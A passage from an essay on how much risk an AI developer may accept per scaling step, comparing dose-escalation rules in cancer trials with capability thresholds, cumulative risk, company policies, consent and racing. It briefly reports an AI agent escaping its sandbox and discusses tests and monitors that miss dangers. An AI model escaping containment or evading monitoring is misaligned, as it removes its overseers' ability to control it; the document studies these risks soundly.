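A developer who accepts a 25 percent risk is therefore treating the crossing as only three times as bad as giving up the benefit of the step. Someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad should accept at most 1 percent, and someone who thinks it is a million times as bad should accept about one in a million. A developer who declines a step now can often take it later with better safeguards, so *B* is usually only the value of having the model sooner, which makes *k* larger.

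Trials that relax their bound are a poor precedent for AI. Tighiouart and Rogatko explain that uncertainty about the MTD is greatest at the start, and that a large overdose becomes less likely as results come in. But the formula already accounts for the size of an overdose, so the bound would stay constant if the investigators' view of how bad overdosing is did not change. When the R115777 investigators raised the bound from 30 to 50 percent, they went from treating an overdose as 2.3 times as bad as an underdose to treating the two as equally bad.

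They had a practical reason to raise the bound, because a trial needs to find the MTD. Wheeler and colleagues mention the concern that under a fixed low bound, the final MTD estimate may be much higher than any dose patients took. An AI developer doesn't need to reach a dangerous threshold. Wheeler and colleagues also warn that if the bound rises on a fixed schedule, the design may recommend a higher dose right after a DLT. Their own version raises the bound only after patients who had no DLT.

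### Waiting for proof of danger

Other designs instead require strong evidence that a dose is too toxic before excluding it. *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions* (Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes such a rule for the Bayesian optimal interval (BOIN) design. Investigators drop a dose and all higher ones only if at least three patients have taken it and there is more than a 95 percent probability that its DLT rate exceeds the target.

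Suppose the target is 30 percent and two of the first three patients at a dose have DLTs. Under the design's standard starting assumption that every DLT rate is equally likely, the probability that the dose is too toxic is then 92 percent. The next patients receive a lower dose, but the trial can return to the higher one later. If all three patients had had DLTs, the probability would have been 99 percent and the trial would have permanently excluded the dose.

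Designers sensibly set the limit this high because a lower one can rule out the right dose after only a few patients. *Bayesian Optimal Interval Design* (Yuan, Hess and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical trial in which this happens at the fourth dose. The next three patients take the third dose without a DLT, so the trial returns to the fourth. By the end, five of the 17 patients given the fourth dose have had DLTs, or 29 percent, which is almost exactly the target rate. A rule that banned doses at 90 percent would have excluded that dose on the evidence of three patients.

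BOIN differs most from the overdose bound at a dose nobody has taken. Under a 25 percent bound, investigators must be at least 75 percent confident that the next dose is not too toxic. BOIN investigators decide from the DLT rate at the current dose, so in the example with no DLTs up to 100 mg, they would go on to 200 mg. The exclusion rule needs results from at least three patients, so it does not protect the first cohort at a new dose.

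Another design, the modified toxicity probability interval design, can keep assigning people to a dose that is very probably too toxic. Yuan and colleagues, who have a competing design, criticise it with an example in which the target is 20 percent and the current dose has a 90 percent chance of being an overdose. The design divides the probability of each range of DLT rates by the range's width and acts on the range with the highest score. The acceptable range, 17 to 23 percent, has a probability of only 9 percent but is so narrow that it scores 1.5, while the overdose range scores 1.17. The next patient therefore gets the same dose.

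An AI developer who pauses only when tests have shown a model to be dangerous is using an exclusion rule. In a trial, the evidence that triggers such a rule might be toxic reactions in three patients, who can usually recover. If the harm from an AI model could be irreversible and widespread, the developer needs a limit on risk that applies before scaling up.

### Three probabilities behind one "per-step risk"

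Even a developer who states such a limit may leave unclear what it limits. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that capabilities are only the source of risk, and breaks the path from a capability to real harm into steps, each with its own estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly separates hazards, meaning what a model could do, from the damage that actually follows. For a scaling step, three probabilities matter most:

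- the chance that the step crosses the threshold;
- the chance that, if it does, nobody notices or the safeguards fail;
- the chance that severe harm follows if both of these happen.

Suppose, for illustration, that these are 20, 10 and 5 percent. Multiplying the first two gives a 2 percent crossing risk, the probability that the step passes the threshold before adequate safeguards are in place. Multiplying all three gives a 0.1 percent chance of severe harm.

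| What "per-step risk" refers to | Chance in this example | Highest acceptable chance if severe harm is a million times as bad as losing the step's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the threshold | 20% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Crossing it without adequate safeguards | 2% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Severe harm | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The limits in the last column differ because most crossings in the example do not end in severe harm. By any of them, the step is about a thousand times too risky. Comparing the probability from one row with the limit from another causes confusion. A developer could truthfully say that this step has a 20 percent risk, meaning of crossing the threshold, or a 0.1 percent risk, meaning of severe harm. A flat limit of 1 percent would forbid the step if it applied to crossing. If it applied to severe harm, it would allow even a step that was certain to cross, since the chance of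 severe harm would then be 0.5 percent.

The overdose bound corresponds best to the 2 percent, because precautions can change which dose is tolerable. In the trial by Yan and colleagues, one patient who took 500 micrograms had severe cytokine release syndrome, an immune reaction. The investigators gave later patients smaller doses first to prepare the immune system, and went as high as 1600 micrograms without seeing the syndrome again above its mildest grade. The groups had only four to six patients, so this is weak evidence that the precaution worked, but it shows why a dose or a capability is too high only relative to its safeguards.

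The later probabilities have to be estimated assuming the earlier events have happened, because a model that is good at one part of an attack will often be good at the others. If half of all models succeed 90 percent of the time at each of two tasks, and the other half succeed 10 percent of the time, the average success rate is 50 percent for each task. Multiplying the averages gives a 25 percent chance of succeeding at both tasks, but the true figure is 41 percent. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) partly addresses this problem by making its estimates for the steps of a cyberattack depend on the same set of benchmark scores.

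Experts have estimated the later part of the chain for biological weapons. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models reached several specified capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. On these figures, reaching the capabilities adds 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk, so a step with a 20 percent chance of reaching them would add 0.24 points, or about one chance in 400 each year. These estimates are opinions about an event with almost no track record, but they show how much smaller the added chance of disaster can be than the chance of crossing the threshold.

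### Warnings below the threshold

The comparison with trials is weakest in how the probabilities are estimated. Investigators can estimate the chance of an overdose because patients react at doses below the MTD. In the trial by Yan and colleagues, four of 30 patients had DLTs although the trial never reached the MTD. If the target is 25 percent, a dose just below the MTD may cause DLTs in 20 percent of patients, and the chance of twelve patients in a row having none would then be only 7 percent. A long run of patients without DLTs is therefore good evidence that the MTD is still some way above the current dose.

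There may be no such warning before an AI threshold. Suppose a dangerous ability will appear without any earlier sign at one of the next ten steps, with each step equally likely. The chance of crossing the threshold at the first step is one in ten. After five safe steps, the threshold must be at one of the remaining five, so the chance at the next step rises to one in five.

Investigators also know exactly what dose they are giving, and are unsure only of where the MTD lies. An AI developer has to estimate both how capable the next model will be and where the danger begins. Koessler and colleagues say it is unclear whether companies' capability thresholds keep risk at an acceptable level. A model could stay below its official threshold and still be too dangerous.

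The best reply is that capability tests can supply the missing warnings. If a model can do half the tasks involved in an attack, that suggests the threshold is near, much as a few DLTs suggest that the MTD is near. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends starting from expert estimates and updating them with test results, just as escalation with overdose control updates its estimates with each new patient's outcome.

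Such tests help less the more often they miss a coming danger. Suppose a developer thinks the next step has a 20 percent chance of crossing the threshold, then tests the current model and gets reassuring results. If the tests are reassuring before 80 percent of safe steps but only 10 percent of dangerous ones, the chance falls to 3 percent. If the testers fail to draw out much of what the model can do, so that the tests are reassuring before half of the dangerous steps, the chance falls only to about 14 percent.

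AI tests also differ from trials in that they measure an ability that may or may not lead to harm, whereas a DLT is an instance of the harm that investigators want to limit. Linking a test score to harm requires a risk model, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes such modelling as nascent, with little or no historical data on rare and severe harms. Statisticians can simulate thousands of trials to see how often a design overdoses patients. Tighiouart and Rogatko (2012), in *Number of Patients per Cohort and Sample Size Considerations*, ran 5,000 for each setting they studied. They had a plausible family of dose-toxicity curves to simulate from, but AI developers have nothing as well established.

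Capability tests can therefore support a loose bound much better than a strict one. In the example above, they could plausibly lower the chance of crossing from 20 percent to below 5 percent. To lower it to one in a million, they would have to miss no more than about three in every million dangerous steps, and no developer has taken enough steps to show that its tests are that reliable.

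## Could a risk of crossing a dangerous AI threshold be justified at all?

Such a risk could be justified in principle, because refusing every such risk also has downsides. But most of what justifies the risk to a cancer patient is missing when an AI company takes a step that could harm everyone. The leading companies also don't state how large a risk they would accept. Their published thresholds describe what a model can do without saying how likely a disaster is.

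### What the companies commit to

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared how three leading companies word their thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold covers a model that removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's covers a model that helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so this wording comes closer to a limit on risk, but Google DeepMind gives no figure for the probability or the size. Anthropic postponed a decision on cyberattacks in its 2025 policy and dropped the category in February 2026. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the companies set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification.

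Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a number that measures the speed of AI progress rather than risk. One way a model can reach the threshold for automated AI research is if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that AI's contribution plausibly explains. For the risks themselves, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument", for instance that their systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. How strong the argument must be and what counts as "substantially" more likely are matters of judgment.

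Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has headings that grade risk in words. One calls it "very unlikely" that the company's models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, meaning that they consistently pursue aims their makers did not intend. Another calls catastrophic harm from such a flaw "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Without numbers, readers can take these words to mean very different probabilities. If "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, the chance that the flaw exists and nothing would stop the harm is 2 percent for a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 5 percent, but 0.04 percent for one who takes it to mean 0.1 percent.

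Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to write down and justify their criteria for accepting a risk. They choose those criteria themselves, and the code sets no maximum probability.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both called for slower scaling, again without naming a probability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts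 text. It wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but doesn't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In trial terms, OpenAI has proposed a series of doses and a condition for moving to the next one, but no target toxicity rate or overdose bound.

Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model, from November to January. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei said no particular incident or concern had prompted the delay. He also called for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, adds that the company will wait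 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic evidently judged that training in November carried more risk than it wanted, but outsiders can't tell whether the most risk it would accept was closer to 1 percent or to one in a million. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes only that people can never reduce the risks to zero but can make them "very small".

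### From an acceptable risk to a capability threshold

A developer that did name an acceptable risk could derive its capability thresholds from it, using a procedure described by Koessler and colleagues. The developer chooses a kind of harm and decides how much added risk it will accept, say an increase of 0.01 percentage points in the chance that terrorists obtain a biological weapon. It then builds a risk model, which traces the paths from a system's abilities to the harm, and looks for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. The developer can also use the model to work out which safeguards would bring the risk back down.

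Anterola and colleagues apply this approach to cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they calculate

expected yearly harm = *N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the average damage from a success. The risk that a model adds is the difference between this figure with the model and without it.

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If society will accept at most another $1 billion a year from a new model, and the model changes only the success rate, the limit on that rate is 4 percent. The capability threshold is the test score that corresponds to a 4 percent success rate. If the developer gives access only to vetted customers, and this halves the added harm, the limit rises to 6 percent. But if criminals actually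 make 100,000 attempts a year, the limit for a public release is only 2.2 percent.

The inputs are uncertain enough for this to matter. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion for the world's yearly damage from cybercrime, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they think there is too little evidence to give a number. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear threshold, and recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety.

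Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds, because the risk estimates are so unreliable. They still see good reasons to write down the acceptable risk. A company that fixes its limit in advance will find it harder to justify a larger risk once it has a valuable model. It may instead convince itself that the risk is lower than it is, which they list as a drawback. An outside body that sets the limit and checks the estimates would help with both problems, and Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate body to set the limit.

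Developers who set a capability threshold are still deciding how much risk to accept, even if they don't state a number. Raman and colleagues point out that a threshold can imply a risk tolerance, much as the 3+3 rule implies a toxicity rate that nobody chose.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* shows how much of this remains unsettled. In standard risk management, people set criteria for acceptable risk during planning and then measure the risk against them. The paper sorts the open problems by whether experts disagree, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or companies fail to do what everyone agrees on. One problem is that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. That undermines any limit on total risk, because a developer can stay below the limit by overlooking a danger.

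### Comparing the risk with the benefit

Economists would look for the acceptable risk by asking what people get in return. Charles Jones does this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which treats AI as a trade between growth and survival. In the simplest version, using AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent risk of human extinction each year. Society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained. It should stop when the welfare from further growth no longer exceeds the expected loss:

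10% × *u*′(*c*) × *c* = 1% × *u*(*c*).

Here *c* is consumption per person, *u*(*c*) is the value of a year of life at that level of consumption, and *u*′(*c*) is the value of a little more consumption. Jones assumes that a year of life is currently worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. That ratio rises as people get richer, and society should stop when it reaches ten.

How soon that happens depends on γ, a number for how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

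| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With γ at 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, however rich people already are. With γ at 2 or 3, welfare has a ceiling, so people who already live comfortably have little to gain by risking their lives for more consumption. Under the second row's assumptions, even unlimited wealth would justify a single gamble only if the risk of extinction were below one in seven. Jones finds that people should accept considerably more risk if AI also lengthens their lives, because they would then be risking years of life to gain more of them.

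These results are useful mainly because they show that two people who agree on everything about AI could still accept different risks, one 2 percent and the other 33 percent, because they value wealth differently. No test of an AI system could settle which of them is right. The model also treats humanity as a single person who receives all the gains and losses.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom arrives at a much higher figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone now alive will eventually die if nothing changes. Suppose people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy young adult's, they could expect about 1,400 years. With a probability *p* that it kills everyone instead, building it raises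 average life expectancy if

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *p* below 97 percent.

The arithmetic is right, but it compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Bostrom also models delay, and under many assumptions the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. Even a small gain in safety can justify waiting, because only about 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent today, a year's delay is worth it for the average person if it lowers the risk below about 19.4 percent. Someone who shares Bostrom's premises could therefore refuse a 20 percent risk now and accept a 15 percent risk in five years.

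The surgery comparison also obscures a conflict between patients. An 80-year-old has roughly a 5 percent chance of dying within the year, so the delay improves that person's chance of survival only if it cuts the risk from 20 percent to below 16. A ten-year-old will almost certainly survive the year and gains from nearly any reduction. A surgeon can operate on one and wait with the other, but superintelligence would affect both at once. Bostrom's calculation also leaves out people who are not yet born, who would lose very little from a delay but everything if humanity died out.

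### Borrowing limits from other industries

Regulators of dangerous industries set far lower limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

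The nuclear figures that people quote in debates about AI refer, in the *Safety Assessment Principles* of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, to the yearly chance that accidents at a site kill a given person outside it. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, the regulator has separate, stricter targets of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year.

The distinction is important for AI. If every person on Earth faced a one-in-a-million risk of death each year, that could mean about 8,000 unconnected deaths a year. It could also mean a one-in-a-million chance each year that everyone dies, and no deaths otherwise. The risk to each person is the same in both cases, but only the second could end humanity.

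Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested limiting the risk of human extinction to about one in 100 million a year. That is far below Jones's 2 percent or Bostrom's 97 percent, but fairly lenient by the standards of nuclear safety. It is only ten times stricter than the lower British target for an accident with 100 deaths, although extinction would kill about 80 million times as many people.

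It is hard to show that a developer meets Russell's limit. Aircraft engineers can get risks down to one in a billion because they know how often parts fail and can install backups. AI developers have no comparable failure rates, and their capability tests can't come close to ruling out a one-in-a-million risk. If a regulator adopted the limit today and demanded proof, it would prohibit any scaling step that might plausibly lead to extinction. Supporters of the limit can accept that result, since in other industries the company has to show that its product is safe. Opponents can reply that the limit is just a ban stated as a number, and that its supporters should argue for a ban openly.

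Some AI executives already compare AI with other industries, but without giving numbers for acceptable risk. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei wrote that the best analogy for AI at its current stage is cars, airplanes or drugs. He proposed letting the government block models with "unacceptable risks" in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could speed up the other three. He added that the most powerful systems may later look more like nuclear materials, and governments may then need more aggressive measures.

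Risk limits borrowed from other industries are decent evidence of how much risk the public lets companies impose, but weaker evidence of the right limit for AI, because each reflects the benefits and alternatives in its own industry. If AI could cure most diseases, people might reasonably accept more risk from it than from a power station, which they could replace with another kind.

### The people who never agreed

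Someone who accepts all of these calculations can still object that a private company has no right to expose people to a risk of death for a benefit they didn't ask for, even if the odds are good. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of those affected among the recognised grounds for accepting a risk. Consent is also one of the six conditions that make the risk in a cancer trial acceptable, and AI developers are far from meeting it. Employees choose their jobs and users accept terms of service, but most of the people who could die in an AI-assisted epidemic have done neither.

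The condition that the harm stays with the person who took the risk also fails, which is why the missing consent is so serious. A developer who misjudges a scaling step could harm people in countries where it has never sold anything.

Bystanders have some prospect of benefit, because they would gain, perhaps enormously, from new medicines and a richer economy. But a trial patient receives both the drug and its side effects, while the gains from AI would be spread unevenly among the people who bear its risks. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 raised $81 billion, Ortutay reports, so its investors have a financial reason to keep scaling that most people lack.

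Some people meet the condition of having few alternatives, but humanity as a whole does not. Amodei's case for AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is partly personal, because his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Slower AI progress could be fatal for someone in that position today. A healthy person has much more to lose and less to gain from haste. AI developers can also often wait for better safeguards, whereas phase I patients usually can't wait for a better drug.

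The right to stop belongs to the developers, not the people at risk. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from its sandbox, a closed environment for training. Nobody outside the company could have forced that pause by withdrawing consent. Some steps also can't be undone. Anterola and colleagues point out that if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, people can copy the model and remove its safety features.

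Whether the harm is treatable depends on the threshold. A company can usually recover from a cyberattack, and a country can recover from many. The harm from an epidemic is treatable only in people who survive it, and extinction is not treatable. A developer would therefore need a different justification for each threshold, and the argument from trials is weakest for the thresholds that risk the most harm.

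One reply to the consent objection is that societies impose risks on people without asking each of them. The operator of a nuclear plant needs a licence from a public authority, not the consent of every neighbour, and voters can change the authority's limits through their representatives. Requiring unanimous consent would let one person veto any technology, including one that makes AI safer. The objection therefore rules out leaving the decision to the company that profits from the risk, though it doesn't rule out every imposed risk.

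OpenAI has accepted much of this in principle. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), it stated that the world's population should democratically decide the limits and defaults of AI systems, and admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for that. In November 2026 it again left society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, without giving a procedure for deciding. Raman and colleagues recommend that developers, governments and other affected groups work out thresholds together.

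The laws that Amodei proposes would give the US government more control over the decision. That would be an improvement, because officials who answer to voters could block a step that a company wants to take. But Americans are only about 4 percent of the people exposed to a global catastrophe. An international agreement would come closer to getting the consent of everyone affected, though not all the governments that signed it would be democratic.

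### When rivals continue

A developer can also argue that stopping would be more dangerous than continuing. Anthropic's policy has moved toward this argument. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards before a model reached the next capability level.

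The current version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

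The argument justifies continuing only if the developer lowers the risk from its rivals by more than it adds to the total risk itself. Suppose rivals will cause a catastrophe with a probability of 10 percent if a careful developer stops. If it continues, it adds a 3 percent risk of its own, but its safety research makes the rivals safer. If that research lowers the rivals' risk to 8 percent, the total is 10.8 percent and the developer should stop. If it lowers the rivals' risk to 6 percent, the total is 8.8 percent and the developer should continue.

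It may also make them more dangerous. Amodei acknowledges that being the leading company speeds up the whole field, although he believes the lead also lets Anthropic pull others towards better practices. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example also induces others to race towards superintelligence, and that the safety standard it sets is "woefully inadequate". Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. They disagree about whether careful work will be enough for much more capable systems, which the record so far can't settle.

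Several developers can use the same argument at once, each citing the others as its reason. Suppose the risk is 1 percent if two companies both stop, 10 percent if only one stops, and 8 percent if neither does. Each company is right to continue if the other does, but the risk is then eight times what it would be if both stopped. The best policy here is for each to promise to stop if the other does. Anthropic has made some commitments of this kind, which apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

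Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, draws a different conclusion from the same worry about rivals. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. The group therefore favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would support resuming only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

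Both sides accept that losing to a rival could be worse than continuing, but they disagree about who has to show that it would be, and when. Lifland would stop first and continue only if negotiations failed, whereas Amodei would continue more slowly while governments work on an agreement. If the harm might be irreversible, that is a good reason to negotiate early, because a country can resume research after a failed pause but can't reverse a catastrophe. This reason weakens the longer the pause lasts and the harder it is to see what rivals are doing.

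The size of a developer's lead roughly limits which pauses it can refuse on the grounds that rivals would overtake it. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that paused for several years would almost certainly lose its lead, but it could often keep it through a six-week pause. So a developer can't refuse a short delay just because rivals would overtake it in a year.

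Even if the argument from rivals succeeds, it shows only that continuing is the lesser evil. If stopping meant a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, the argument would justify a step with a 40 percent risk, which nobody would call acceptable. Governments would still have strong reason to change the situation that made such a step the best option.

### What it costs to refuse every risk

A developer that accepted no risk could never take a step that might cross a dangerous threshold. It could not be sure that stopping was safe either, because rivals might continue and people would keep dying of diseases that AI could help cure. Amodei similarly writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. Koessler and colleagues note that companies necessarily accept some risk whenever they decide to train or release a frontier model.

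This is a sound argument against a limit of zero, but it doesn't establish how far above zero the limit should be. To decide that, we have to compare the harm a particular delay does with the risk it removes. Around 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent one in ten of those deaths, a six-week delay would result in about 700,000 deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 12,000. A fifty-year delay would have to lower it by nearly 4 percentage points, which could still be worthwhile for someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and believes the time would remove most of it.

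## How does the risk add up over many steps, and how could a total be divided?

A developer that accepts a 1 percent risk 20 times has accepted about 18 percent in total. This total is the cumulative risk, the probability that the harmful event happens at least once over a whole series of steps. If every scaling step has the same crossing risk *r*, and the outcome of one step has no bearing on the next, all *n* steps go well with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The rest is

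cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

| Crossing risk per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 25% | 94% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

A developer that applied the 25 percent overdose bound from cancer trials to each step would almost certainly cross the threshold within 20 steps. To keep the total risk at 1 percent over 20 steps, it could accept only about 0.05 percent per step, or one in 2,000. With risks this small, dividing the total by the number of steps gives nearly the same answer as the formula.

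### Why trials can ignore this sum

Investigators could do the same sum for DLTs. In the four-dose example at the beginning, a trial with a 20 percent target had about a 95 percent chance of seriously harming at least one of its 18 patients. Nobody tries to limit that figure, because each step of a trial exposes new patients, and the tenth patient does not bear the risks that the first nine took. The harms are also separate, so a trial with twice as many patients and twice as many DLTs is no worse for any one patient. And a DLT doesn't end the trial, because investigators use it to choose the next dose.

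With AI, the same eight billion people are exposed at every step, as if a single patient took every dose in a trial. A catastrophe could also end the whole enterprise.

That patient's risk doesn't follow the formula either. The DLT rates in the four-dose example were 8, 17, 28 and 44 percent, and if the risks were independent, a patient who took all four doses would have a 69 percent chance of a DLT. But suppose each patient has a personal limit, as Storer assumed, and the doses don't build up in the body. Someone who tolerates the third dose would then have tolerated the first two. The chance of a DLT over all four doses is therefore just the 44 percent at the highest one, regardless of how many doses the patient takes to reach it.

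### A threshold at an unknown height

A capability threshold may work like a personal limit. In the earlier example, the developer's threshold is equally likely to lie in any of the next ten steps. If no earlier step has crossed it, the risk of crossing it at step *k* is 1/(11 − *k*).

| Step | Crossing risk if all earlier steps were safe | Cumulative risk up to this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
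| 5 | 17% | 50% |
| 8 | 33% | 80% |
| 9 | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

Ten independent steps, each with a 10 percent risk, would have a cumulative risk of 65 percent. Here the cumulative risk is 100 percent, and each step completed without harm raises the risk of the next.

The risk rises steeply because we assumed that the threshold must lie within the ten steps. If there is an even chance that it lies further up or doesn't exist, the risk of crossing it rises only from 5 percent at the first step to 9 percent at the tenth. A long safe record should therefore worry or reassure a developer depending on what it believed, before it started, about where the threshold lay and whether there was one.

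Taking smaller steps doesn't by itself lower the cumulative risk. If the developer in the first example halves each step, the first half-step has a crossing risk of 5 percent instead of 10. But it takes ten half-steps to get halfway up, and the cumulative risk by then is still 50 percent.

Smaller steps help if the pauses between them bring warnings. Suppose signs of danger appear only within one full step below the threshold, and each pause in that stretch has a 50 percent chance of producing a warning that makes the developer stop. With full steps there is one such pause, so a developer that would otherwise climb the whole range has a 50 percent chance of crossing the threshold. With half-steps there are two such pauses. The middle column of the table assumes the warnings are independent. The last column assumes a 20 percent chance that the tests can't detect this ability at all, and otherwise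 a 62.5 percent chance of a warning at each pause, which keeps the chance of crossing with full steps at 50 percent.

| Size of steps | Chance of crossing, independent warnings | Chance of crossing, tests may be blind |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 50% | 50% |
| Half | 25% | 31% |
| Quarter | 6% | 22% |
| Eighth | 0.4% | 20% |

(The figures ignore thresholds so near the starting point that fewer pauses come before them.) If the tests may be blind, no number of pauses can bring the risk below 20 percent. The developer would have to use the pauses to build a different kind of test, or safeguards that work even if the tests fail. Adequate safeguards reduce the total directly, because a crossing risk counts only crossings without them.

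### When the tests share an error

The cumulative risk can't exceed the sum of the steps' separate risks, whether or not the steps are independent. If steps tend to fail together, the cumulative risk is lower than the formula for independent steps gives, because several of the failures would fall in the same series of steps.

The danger is that one error can make every estimate too low at once. Suppose a developer estimates a crossing risk of 0.05 percent for each of 20 steps, for a total of 1 percent. There is a 5 percent chance, though, that its tests overlook a whole type of danger, in which case the true risk is 5 percent per step and 64 percent over the series. The cumulative risk is then

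0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 64% = 4.2%.

Most of the total risk comes from the possibility that the tests are wrong. If the developer makes the limit ten times stricter but keeps the same tests, the total falls only to 3.3 percent. The developer would do better to spend the effort finding out what the tests miss.

Shared errors do even more damage when safeguards are meant to back each other up. Three independent safeguards that each fail once in 100 times would all fail together once in a million. But if a single flaw that disables all three occurs once in 1,000 times, all three will fail together about once in 1,000 times. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), warns that the independence assumed in safety calculations may not exist in practice, and calls for specific studies of shared causes, such as a mistake in the specification or in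 maintenance. AI developers who use the same model to write the code, test it and monitor it would need such studies at least as much.

### Step hazard and state hazard

The risk considered so far comes only from increases in capability. An AI system that stays at the same capability can also be dangerous, because the longer it runs, the more chances it has to do harm. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes both kinds of danger in one model, using a distinction from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Step hazard is the danger from each advance in capability, and state hazard is the danger that builds up with time spent at a given capability.

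Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, measures capability *F* on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, AI fully automates software engineering. At 1, it beats the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The hazard per month is

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *F*′] × *e*^(−*S*),

where *h* is the state hazard per month, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability, and *F*′ is the speed of progress. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and each additional 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) halves the hazard. Adding up λ over all the months gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is

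*P* = 1 − *e*^(−*H*).

This is the continuous version of the formula for independent steps. Without any safety knowledge, the cumulative hazard splits into two sums over the capability range:

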